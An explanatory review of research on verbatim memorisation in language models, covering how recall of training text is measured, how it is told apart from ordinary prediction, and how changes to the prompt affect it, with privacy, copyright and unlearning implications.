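# Whether memorised sequences in language models depend on their prompts

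## What does it mean for a model to have memorised a sequence?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, called its training data, and can reproduce parts of it word for word, including software licences, news articles, long stretches of source code and sometimes a private person's contact details. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation. They usually test for it by giving a model the opening of a passage from the training data and checking whether it produces the rest. Every such test uses a prompt, which is everything the model receives before it begins to generate. A successful recall therefore has two possible sources, the prompt and the model, and it is hard to determine how much each contributes.

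### How a language model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, noted that the optimal solution to this task would be to memorise what follows every prefix in the data. Real models are far from that optimum, but they can still reproduce individual passages perfectly. Carlini and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-2, whose average error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on text it had never seen. They recovered 604 training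 passages from it, including one that gave an individual's name, address, phone number and fax number.

To generate text, a program picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the output can vary from run to run. Users can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with the temperature setting, or restrict the draw to the few most probable tokens (top-k sampling).

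Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can use these to test what the model could recall before and after it was trained on a given passage. Much of the research on memorisation uses Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, because the models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data are public.

Pythia, GPT-2 and most other current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position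 into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head reads the residual streams there and at earlier positions, gives some more weight than others, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

Each layer also has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what to add when a pattern appears. If this interpretation is right, weights can hold an association that has no effect until a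 matching input arrives.

### Two ways to score recall

The standard test splits a training sequence into a prefix and the suffix that follows it. The researcher gives the model the prefix and compares its output with the suffix. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, called a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token text precedes it in the training data and makes the model produce it under greedy decoding. In their example, the model receives "My phone number is" and returns the digits that followed those words in training. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, set both parts at 32 tokens for Pythia. *k*-extractable has come to mean, as in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), that the first *k* tokens of a sequence make the model produce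 the next *k* exactly. A prefix that makes the model produce the suffix is a trigger.

32-extractability is an all-or-nothing measure. A model that gets 31 of 32 tokens right fails, and an early wrong token can cause further errors because it becomes part of the input for later tokens. Biderman and colleagues therefore also counted the share of suffix tokens that match. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that during Pythia's training, 32-extractability lags behind the token-by-token growth of recall. To save computation, Biderman and colleagues ran the test only on the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence.

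The other score is a probability. For a 32-token suffix with tokens s₁ to s₃₂,

P(suffix | prefix) = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₃₂ | prefix, s₁, …, s₃₁).

A suffix's generation probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens, given the prefix and the tokens before it. One can calculate it without sampling by running the prefix and the true suffix through the model together and reading off each token's probability. Papers often give the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the generation probability to calculate how likely a user is to see the suffix over repeated attempts. If the generation probability is *p*, the chance that the suffix appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

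Two sequences can both be 32-extractable and have very different generation probabilities. Suppose a model gives every token of a 32-token suffix a probability of 0.99, provided the tokens before it are correct. The generation probability is 0.99³², or about 0.72, and three sampling attempts will almost certainly produce the suffix. If each token's probability is 0.6 instead, the generation probability falls to 0.6³², about 8 in 100 million, and a user would need about 12.5 million attempts on average to see the suffix once. Both sequences are 32-extractable because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and a token with a probability above one half is always the most probable.

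Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, count a 32-token suffix as exposed when the natural logarithm of its generation probability is above −16, equivalent to a probability of roughly 0.61 for each token. A suffix with a probability of 0.99 per token scores −0.3 and passes, while one with 0.6 per token scores −16.35 and just misses. Whether the second suffix counts as recalled therefore depends on which paper's rule one uses, even when the model and prompt stay the same.

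Greedy decoding can also miss a memorised sequence. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia's largest model. The first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix were each the model's top choice, the 37th was its second choice, and the rest were top choices again. Greedy decoding chose a different 37th token and did not return to the suffix. Under top-k sampling, the full suffix had a 16.2% chance of appearing, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

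### Memorisation and extraction

Memorisation concerns what a model contains, whereas the measures discussed so far cover only its output. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a piece of training data as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model by any means. It reserves the term "extraction" for cases where a user deliberately makes the model generate that copy. Memorisation happens during training and is reflected in the weights, while extraction happens later, through a prompt, and is researchers' main evidence of memorisation.

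A model may complete a passage correctly because the passage is easy to predict, so researchers calibrate their thresholds on similar text that the model never saw. A failure to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. Carlini and Lee's team extracted 33% of their test sequences from a six-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% from the same weights with 450. Testing with only 50 tokens would have missed many memorised sequences. Neither figure is an estimate for the training data as a whole, because the test set leaned heavily towards passages that occur many times in that data.

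A memorised sequence can leave a measurable trace in a model's weights even when no realistic amount of sampling from a given prompt would reveal it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model trained on *The Da Vinci Code*, would generate overlapping 50-token stretches of the book. Stretches covering 68.5% of the text had a higher probability than any comparable prose in a later book by the same author, which could not have been in the training data. Yet only 12.3% of the text had at least a 95% chance of being generated verbatim within 100,000 attempts. The weakest of the memorised stretches had probabilities near 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, reaching a 95% chance of generating one of those would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

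Hayes and colleagues add a disclaimer that models do not "contain" bitwise copies of their training data, whereas Cooper and Grimmelmann insist that memorised data are in the model. (Cooper is an author of both papers.) The statements are compatible because the weights can carry enough information to rebuild a sentence given the right input, even though nobody can search them for that sentence as one searches a document.

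### Three meanings of "depends on the prompt"

In the most familiar sense, a memorised sequence depends on its prompt if the model stops reproducing it when the prompt changes. Researchers test this by cutting, rewording or adding words to the prompt and checking the output. In an early example, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "3.14159", and greedy decoding produced the first 25 digits of π. With "pi is 3.14159", it produced the first 799. Dependence in this sense is a matter of degree, and a result covers only the prompts tested.

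One can also ask whether the trigger causes each recalled token. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this by replacing the model's internal values at the trigger with values from unrelated text, a technique called an interchange intervention. Some tokens of a memorised passage changed, but others stayed the same, and these often depended on text closer to them, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one.

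That finding is easy to misread, because every recited token joins the context for the next. Suppose a memorised suffix has an opening bracket as its tenth token and the closing bracket as its fifteenth. If a researcher disturbs the trigger after the model has recited fourteen tokens, attention heads can still read the opening bracket in the context, and the model may well close it. If the researcher replaces the trigger before generation starts, the model probably never recites the opening bracket at all. The closing bracket depends on the trigger indirectly, through the earlier tokens that the trigger led the model to recite. So changing the trigger can make the whole recitation fail even though many of its tokens don't depend on the trigger directly.

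The remaining meaning concerns whether the weights store the information regardless of the prompt. Ordinary prompting does not change the weights, so they hold the same information for every prompt. The dispute is over how much of the recalled text they hold. If the prompt supplies the text, as when a user asks a model to repeat a sentence, the model's output is not evidence that the weights hold that text. The economist Tyler Cowen took this further, joking that a toothpick contains the day's *New York Times* if you measure and translate it in just the right way. In that case, the instructions for reading the toothpick would supply all the information. But a short prefix from a news article does not contain the hundreds of words that follow. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that when a model reproduces memorised words, the information must be encoded in its parameters, since "There is nowhere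 else it could be."

I think their argument needs one qualification.

A model that is good at predicting English will get some of the words in any passage right without having memorised them. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may memorise only some of a passage's tokens and predict the rest as it would in any other text. The weights would then hold enough to rebuild the passage without holding a separate record of all of it.

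### What turns on the distinction

The behavioural question matters for privacy because the prompt needed to extract data determines who can get it. Carlini, Lee and their colleagues point out that if a model outputs a phone number only after an exact 100-token prefix, an attacker without the original document will probably never see it. They add that this also makes auditing harder, because an auditor without the right prefix may conclude that the model has no memorised private data.

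Copyright disputes often depend on whether a model stores the works it was trained on. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 over articles that its models had reproduced, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. Much of the responsibility moves to the user if copying happens only when the model is prompted, but stays with the developer if the model itself is a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where extracting the work is straightforward, which would make the legal status of the weights depend on how easily prompts can extract it. A Munich court has held that Suno, a music generator, reproduced songs by memorising them in its model, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), which contrasts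 the ruling with an earlier British one in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. At the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, considers the trained model separately from the copying done during training.

The same difficulty affects claims that a passage has been removed from a model. A developer who has tried to delete a passage will naturally test the prompt that used to produce it, but the passage may still be recoverable from another prompt even if that one no longer produces it. Huang and colleagues tested methods meant to make models unlearn text, and found that the models recited longer stretches of the supposedly deleted passages when the researchers reworded the prompt or started it at a different point.

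## How can recall be told apart from good prediction?

A good model will write the next row of a numbered table it has never seen, given a few rows, and it may well complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". If such text also occurs in the training data, the standard test counts it as memorised, even if the model only predicted it. This error is especially misleading in research on prompts, because a researcher who rewords the prompt and still gets "John Doe" could conclude that the model has memorised a sequence that hardly depends on its prompt. Researchers need to know how often the same test would succeed through prediction alone before they ask how far recall depends on the prompt. They can estimate this by running the test on similar text that the model never saw, or on a second model trained without the text in question.

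### Comparing with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues turned the first approach, the matched comparison, into a statistical test. The researcher first fixes the procedure: the model, the decoding method, the rule for choosing prompts and the score, which is usually the suffix's generation probability. The researcher then collects the passages to be tested, called candidates, and control passages that resemble them in source, format and length but that the model cannot have seen. For Wikipedia, the controls can come from entries written after the training data ended. Scoring the controls by the same procedure shows how high a passage can score just by being predictable.

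For a candidate *s* and *N* control passages, the conformal p-value is

p(s) = (1 + number of control passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

The p-value is the candidate's place in the combined ranking, as a fraction of the whole. If the candidate were another unseen passage, it would be equally likely to land anywhere in that ranking, so it would have at most a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. Before looking at any scores, the researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, which is the chance of calling an unseen passage memorised. A candidate is called memorised if its p-value is no higher than that rate.

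Suppose there are 99 control passages and the acceptable false-positive rate is 5%. The candidate must rank in the top five of the 100 scores, so it has to beat the fifth-highest control score. If three control passages score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is (1 + 3)/100, or 0.04, and it passes. If five do, its p-value is 0.06 and it fails. Even a candidate that beats all 99 has a p-value of 0.01, so a researcher who wants a false-positive rate below 1% needs more control passages.

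The 5% is an average over all the sets of control passages the researcher might have drawn, and any one set may be unusually easy or hard to predict. Cooper and colleagues give a formula for this variation, which applies when the passages are independent random draws. For 99 control passages and a threshold at the fifth-highest score, the formula puts the true false-positive rate between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of the sets. The 5% also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 1,000 unseen passages should expect up to 50 false alarms.

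### How much apparent recall is prediction?

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data with 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The certified false-positive rate from the control passages was 1.84%, about a quarter of that figure, so attributing every match in the training text to memorisation would have overstated it.

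With 50-token suffixes, the model's success rate fell to 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the unseen control passages. The 0.04% comes from a single control passage, which contained older text that the model had probably seen. With one-token suffixes, the model was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the control passages.

Longer suffixes give stronger evidence even though the model reproduces fewer of them. This is clearer with generation probabilities than with greedy decoding. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as evidence of memorisation, because a few unseen suffixes also had probabilities close to 1. A 50-token suffix needed only 8.9 in a million, equivalent to about 0.79 per token. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the procedure detected memorisation in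 2.64% of training passages with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% with 10-token ones.

The comparison also needs no special rule to exclude prompts that contain the answer. Carlini and colleagues noticed in 2020 that, under their definition, a model would "know" any string that a prompt asked it to repeat, so they used only short prefixes. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. It repeated 70.1% of the first group and 70.6% of the second. Because such prompts raise the control scores as much as the candidates' scores, no candidate can pass.

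Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a text counts as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this criterion, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after their model, Llama 2 13B, was trained. That prompt included several words from the remark. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but finding a shorter prompt is not enough to show it.

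A matched comparison depends on well-chosen control passages. If they are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the researcher will overestimate memorisation. If some of them were in the training data, the threshold will be too high and the researcher will miss memorised text. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia control passages contained older text, and removing them raised the estimated share of memorised candidates from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. Control books can also contain older text. The control for *The Hunger Games* was a 2025 novel from the same series, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Sometimes no close match exists, as with Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, because the author is dead.

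A researcher who rewords or shortens the candidates' prompts must do the same to the control passages' prompts, because a threshold calculated from intact prompts is a poor guide to what a model can predict from altered ones.

### Training with and without the text

Even a well-chosen control passage is a different text from the candidate. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same text on two models. They further trained two copies of a Pythia checkpoint, a control and a treatment model, on the same data in the same order, except that they replaced small parts of the treatment model's data with new sequences, each repeated at regular intervals. If the treatment model reproduces a sequence and the control model doesn't, the inserted copies are almost certainly the reason.

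To ensure the sequences were new to Pythia, Huang and colleagues took 100 passages of 256 tokens from news reports, Wikipedia, scientific papers, novels and computer code, all published after the cutoff date of Pythia's training data. They then checked that no passage shared more than 50 consecutive characters with that data. They also made a copy of each passage with its tokens in random order to see how a model handles text with almost no predictable structure. They later used these pairs of models to run causal tests on single tokens and to compare early with late checkpoints.

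Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from 120 sequences that the treatment model had memorised. The control model also predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly, so about a quarter of what looked like recalled text needed no memorising. The share is probably higher for large models and ordinary prose, because these models were small (160 million parameters) and some of the sequences were shuffled. The control model still did not come close to reciting the sequences, which would have required it to predict every token in a row correctly.

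This design is impractical for most purposes because it requires further training and works only for sequences chosen in advance. Researchers can't use it to find out which passages a finished commercial model has memorised.

### Can a model memorise a text it has seen once?

Language models sometimes recite sequences that seem to occur only once in their training data. If this were common, a single mention of someone's address could be enough for a model to reveal it. Huang and colleagues studied such cases in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. In their sample, 94% of the memorised sequences occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They read the remaining 6% and sorted them into four kinds.

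| Kind | Share | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard wording, with the variable part usually given in the prompt | Program code that repeats a name from the prompt in a fixed pattern |
| Variation | 21% | A common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A Bible passage with its verse numbers |
| Induction | 17% | A counting or repeating pattern | Rows of a table in which each number rises by one |
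| Composition | 8% | Common parts combined by a rule that the prompt makes clear | A list of medical abbreviations with their full names |

Two errors made it look as if the model had memorised sequences from a single exposure. In some cases the text appeared many times in the training data, but a search for exact matches had missed the copies with different spacing or punctuation. In others a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already generate it or something very close to it, so the model had not memorised it.

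Huang and colleagues also tested single exposure directly by inserting each of 16 sequences into the training data once. With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited at most about 12 tokens on average, and about 5 tokens of the shuffled versions. Two features of the test should have made memorising easier than in Pythia's real training. The learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights, was about twice its normal value, and each sequence had more influence because Pythia's real batches contained 1,024 examples. A model of this size is therefore very unlikely to memorise an arbitrary 32-token sequence after seeing it once. The experiment does not show whether much larger models can.

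### Recited, reconstructed, recollected or guessed

The table's categories overlap with those in an earlier paper, *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, which divides 32-extractable sequences into three classes. A sequence that occurs more than five times in the training data counts as recitation. One that occurs less often but follows a repeating or counting template counts as reconstruction. Everything else is recollection, which is meant to cover text that a model has memorised from only a few copies.

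Because the taxonomy sorts sequences by number of copies first, it classifies a counting pattern that occurs ten times as recitation, even though the model could have continued the pattern without memorising it. The template rule also misses some repetitive text. For example, one sequence from a software project's configuration file consists of near-identical lines, each listing a different component. It has five copies, and the taxonomy classifies it as recollection.

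In *Guess or Recall?* (2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier examined whether the three classes correspond to different processes inside a model. They recorded Pythia's attention weights, which show how much each token position draws on each earlier one, while the model processed the sequences. They then trained small image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's class from these weights. If the classes reflect different ways of producing text, the networks should be able to distinguish them.

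They had trouble with recollection, which they often confused with the other classes. Dentan and colleagues scored each class from 0 to 100%, counting both missed and wrongly assigned sequences against it, and judged a taxonomy by its worst class. The original taxonomy, with non-memorised text as a fourth class, scored 64.7%. They compared 54 alternatives, and the best scored 89.0%. It has just three classes:

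- **Non-memorised** text is not 32-extractable.
- **Guessed** text is 32-extractable and either follows a repeating or counting template or has a suffix that overlaps with its prefix by at least half, on one of two measures of shared wording.
- **Recalled** text is 32-extractable and meets neither condition for guessing.

Having three classes instead of four explains only part of the new taxonomy's higher score. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfection 100, the original taxonomy gets about 53 and the new one about 84. Most of the improvement came from ignoring the number of copies, since a three-class version with the original template rule and no measure of shared wording scored 87.7%. Text with few copies seems to have no attention pattern of its own, which fits Huang and colleagues' doubts about memorisation from a single exposure.

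The result is weaker evidence that the "guessed" sequences are guesses. Repetition between a prefix and its suffix produces a diagonal line in the attention weights, so a network should easily detect a class that Dentan and colleagues defined partly by repetition. They had no control model, trained without these sequences, to show that such a model would complete them. They also left out the MLPs, which may store part of what a model has memorised, and used only Pythia models.

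### Is the suffix tied to its own prefix?

"John Doe" shares no words with "The murder was committed by", so a rule based on shared wording would not class it as a guess. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a way to find common phrases like this without training a second model. For a prefix *p* and suffix *s*, they calculate

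P(s | p) / P(s).

The numerator is the probability of generating the suffix after its own prefix. The denominator is the average probability of generating it after prefixes drawn at random from the training data, estimated from 5,000 such prefixes. If a suffix has a probability of 0.3 after its own prefix and 0.1 on average after others, the ratio is 3 and the suffix is probably just common. If the average is instead 0.0001, the ratio is 3,000 and the suffix is closely tied to its prefix.

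A sequence counts as memorised under this metric if P(s | p) and the ratio are both high enough. Tiwari and colleagues set the threshold for P(s | p) at 0.01 for four-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token ones. They set the threshold for the ratio separately for each model, using the average ratio for a set of easily predicted suffixes.

In the largest LLaMA and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for four-token names of people, places and organisations. They also tested 1,000 sequences from a public data-extraction competition, each of which occurs only once in the training data, and classed around 40% of them as common. This is further reason to doubt that a model that reproduces a rare sequence must have memorised it from one copy.

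To check the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with and without each of 50 Wikipedia passages. The difference in the suffix's log probability between the two models measures counterfactual memorisation, the effect of training on that passage. This difference correlated with the logarithm of the ratio at 0.71. The ratio therefore gives a rough idea of which sequences a compute-intensive retraining experiment would identify, although 50 passages is a small sample.

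The absolute values are harder to accept. Tiwari and colleagues report a ratio of 3.0 for the name Leon Jaworski after the words "special prosecutor". If this example met their first condition, the model must give the name an average probability of more than 0.003 after random passages. It would then write the name of this Watergate prosecutor after about one in every 300 unrelated texts, which seems far too often. Tiwari and colleagues recommend using the ratio to rank sequences and caution against treating it as a calibrated measure of counterfactual memorisation.

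A more basic problem with the ratio is that P(s) comes from the same model, which has trained on the suffix. Suppose a model has memorised a software licence so thoroughly that it often produces the text after unrelated prompts. P(s) will be high and the ratio low, so the metric will class the licence as common text rather than memorised text. A researcher can't use this metric to select memorised sequences and then test whether they depend on their prompts, because it favours sequences that do.

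This test can also wrongly count predictable text as memorised. The next row of a numbered table is very likely after the previous rows and very unlikely after anything else, so its ratio is very high, even though a model that had never seen the table could write it. Control passages with the same kind of pattern, or a control model, would reveal this error.

### When models complete text removed from their training data

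*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) raised a more general doubt about extraction as evidence of recall. Liu and colleagues took sequences that a model could complete, removed them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them. Tiwari and colleagues take this as evidence that models can reproduce a text by generalising from related patterns, without recalling it.

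Cooper and colleagues reply that Liu's team did not remove near-duplicates. If a model was trained on a copy of a passage with different punctuation, they still count completing the original as memorisation. They add that a completion can only be judged against a baseline. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% is expected to pass about one unseen passage in a thousand, so finding a few such passages doesn't discredit it.

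I find the reply convincing for close copies, but it depends on how similar two texts must be to count as the same.

Researchers have to choose how closely an output must match the training text to count as recall. When testing for near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token suffix. Separately, Tiwari and colleagues trained models on sequences that shared only 20% of their tokens with a target. Counterfactual memorisation rose as they replaced these sequences with exact copies of the target. If a model pieced a passage together from many such partial matches, most of the wording would come from its training data, even though there would be no single near-duplicate to recall.

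## How much can the prompt be changed before recall fails?

How much the prompt can change before recall fails depends on the model, how often the passage appeared in its training data, and which part of the prompt changes. One language model reproduced 8,000 tokens of a book from a prompt of only 50 tokens. Another reproduced almost none of a memorised passage after researchers changed a single word of its prefix. Researchers have also tried shortening the prefix, starting it further into the text, and putting other text in front of it.

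### Replacing a single token

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text and code. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from the Pile and compared its greedy output with the next 50. The output matched exactly for 442 passages. They then ran the model again with only one token of the prompt replaced by a random token from the vocabulary, and repeated this for each of the 50 positions.

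They scored each output by the number of correct tokens before the first mistake. In one passage, replacing the word "email" cut the score by 45, from 50 to 5, even though "email" came about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. Other memorised passages also had a few distinctive tokens with large effects, sometimes very early in the prefix. (Stoehr and colleagues also found an attention head that concentrates on rare tokens like these.)

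A score of 5 may mean that the model stopped reproducing the passage from the sixth token on, or that it got only that token wrong and the next 44 right. The first seems to have been more common, because most of the altered outputs were grammatical, sensible continuations that differed from the original.

Stoehr and colleagues compared 50 memorised passages with 50 that the model had not memorised. On average, replacing a token in the prefix changed less of the output for the memorised passages. In both groups, tokens near the end of the prefix had the most influence.

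Their explanation is that ordinary text has many continuations that are almost equally likely, so a small disturbance can switch the model from one to another. Suppose a model gives the next token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.99 and its second choice 0.005. A change to the prefix has to reduce the ratio between them nearly 200-fold before greedy decoding picks the other token. If the two probabilities are 0.35 and 0.30, as they might be in ordinary prose, a reduction of about 15% is enough. A model can therefore still recall a memorised passage after a token in the prefix is changed because the correct continuation is so much more probable than the alternatives, even if the model relies heavily on the prefix.

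This method also misses tokens that can stand in for one another. If a prefix contains both a book's title and its main character's name, either one may be enough to identify the passage. A researcher who changes one token at a time would then see no effect and conclude that neither matters, although replacing both might stop the recitation. The results also come from a single very small model.

### Shortening the prefix

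It is hard to tell in natural text how much of a prefix a model needs for recall and how much just helps it predict. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using random strings, which a model can't predict better than chance without memorising them. They trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a string of 1,024 letters for 100 passes and tested it at intervals.

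To test a letter, they kept the few letters immediately before it and replaced everything earlier with random letters from the same alphabet. They did this ten times with different random letters and counted the test as a success if the model's most frequent prediction was correct.

With more passes over the string, the model needed fewer of the preceding letters to predict the next one. After five or ten passes, it predicted badly however many preceding letters it was given. By the 30th pass, with a 26-letter alphabet, it could predict nearly every letter from a preceding stretch shorter than 5–10% of the string.

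The model needed more letters in the prompt when the alphabet was smaller, and arithmetic explains at least part of this. In a random 1,024-letter string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet, any three consecutive letters have only about a 6% chance of occurring again elsewhere, so they nearly always identify a single place. Identifying a place equally reliably takes five consecutive letters with a seven-letter alphabet and 14 with a two-letter alphabet. A shorter prompt would match several places that continue differently, and even a perfect memory of the string would not determine which continuation was correct. In a model trained on ordinary text, a prompt has to distinguish its passage from everything else the model has learned, which limits how short the prompt can be.

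So the number of tokens in a prefix matters less than how well they identify the passage. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) tested this by training small GPT-2-style models on five sets of 2,000 random sequences. Every prefix carried 240 bits of information, but its length ranged from 120 tokens with a vocabulary of four to 24 tokens with a vocabulary of 1,024. The suffixes were of the same kind in all five sets.

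The models memorised the suffixes fastest when the prefixes were shortest. With a vocabulary of four, any two prefixes have the same token at about a quarter of their positions, so a model must combine many tokens to tell them apart, whereas one or two tokens are usually enough with a vocabulary of 1,024. Álvarez Lucendo measured how quickly models learned, not how well a trained model recalls a suffix from a shortened prefix. Similar experiments with natural language showed no detectable effect, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain so many overlapping clues.

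A few identifying letters were not quite enough for Speicher and colleagues' Pythia model to recall a string accurately. When they deleted the earlier part of the string instead of replacing it, accuracy fell drastically. It also fell when they filled that part with one repeated letter. Random letters from the right alphabet restored accuracy, and using half or twice as many as in the original made little difference.

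Those random letters only indicated what kind of text the model was continuing, not which letter came next. Recall can therefore depend on a part of the prompt unrelated to the memorised sequence. A test that cuts a prefix down to its last few tokens removes this general information along with the specific words, so if recall fails, either loss could be the cause.

The result also depends on how a model encodes token positions. GPT-2 and Meta's OPT assign a separate code to each position in the prompt, counted from the start. For these older models, the content of the earlier text hardly mattered as long as the remaining tokens kept their original positions. Deleting the first 100 tokens of a prompt would therefore be a much bigger change for them than replacing those tokens.

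These experiments differ greatly from ordinary recitation. Speicher and colleagues tested the model on one letter at a time and gave it the correct preceding letters, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes. The model had also been trained on the same string dozens of times in a row. Models with no previous training could not recall the string from short prefixes, which suggests that models learn to rely on the most recent tokens during earlier training on ordinary text.

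### Starting further into the text

Developers usually cut training data into segments of a fixed length, which the model processes one at a time. Many tests of memorisation take their prefix from the start of a segment, as Biderman and colleagues did with Pythia. A user's prompt is more likely to begin partway through one. The offset of a prefix is the number of tokens between the start of the segment and the start of the prefix.

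*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of offset by training three models from scratch, with one, three and eight billion parameters. Their design followed Meta's Llama models. About 98% of the training data was educational web text, and the rest came from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Xu and colleagues sorted book excerpts into groups of 500 and controlled how often each group appeared in training, from once to 128 times. Each 8,192-token excerpt filled an entire segment.

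Most tests used a 500-token suffix and a score called Rouge-L. This score finds the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the output and the true suffix, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the suffix. Unrelated passages score about 0.18 because they share common words, so a score near that means no recall.

When the prefix was the first 500 tokens of an excerpt, recall depended strongly on repetition and model size. After eight exposures, the smallest model scored 0.18 and the largest 0.19. After 128, they scored 0.74 and 0.97.

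Much shorter prefixes also worked. Xu and colleagues gave the largest model only the first 50 tokens of 500 excerpts it had been trained on 128 times, and it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of them. It did the same for 131 of the excerpts it had been trained on 64 times, and for 46 of those it had been trained on 32 times. After 16 exposures, its longest perfect reproduction was 5,000 tokens, and after eight it was 50. The smallest model's longest was 7,000 tokens, for a single excerpt. These results strongly support Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument that the information must be in the weights.

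Recall dropped sharply when the prefix began slightly after the start of the excerpt. At offsets of 64 or 128 tokens, about a paragraph in, all three models needed much longer prefixes to recite a substantial amount, and none did as well as it had from the start. Using a bigger model did not help much, as the eight-billion-parameter model did slightly worse at these offsets than the three-billion one. When recall failed, the models often fell into repetitive loops, whereas GPT-Neo usually wrote a plausible alternative.

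Xu and colleagues tested whether this could be explained by the special marker at the start of each segment, since the models might have learned to start reciting when they saw it and to rely less on the words themselves. They retrained the smallest model with its attention to the marker blocked. Recall from the opening barely changed, and it still declined as the offset grew. At an offset of 50, with prefixes of 750 to 1,500 tokens, the retrained model recalled up to about 40 more tokens out of 500 than the original.

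The opening is therefore so effective because of its words, its position at the start of the segment, or both, rather than because of the marker. The experiment doesn't separate the two, since a prefix with an offset of 100 lacks the first 100 tokens and also places the remaining tokens 100 positions earlier than they were in training. Putting 100 tokens of unrelated text in front of the prefix would restore the positions but not the words, and so show which of the two matters.

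Xu and colleagues also looked for a way to prevent recitation. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with unrelated passages from other books, so that the repeated text always came deep inside a segment and followed different material. They then trained new models and tested them with prefixes from the repeated part. Even after 128 exposures, both the smallest and the largest model scored 0.18, the same as for unrelated text.

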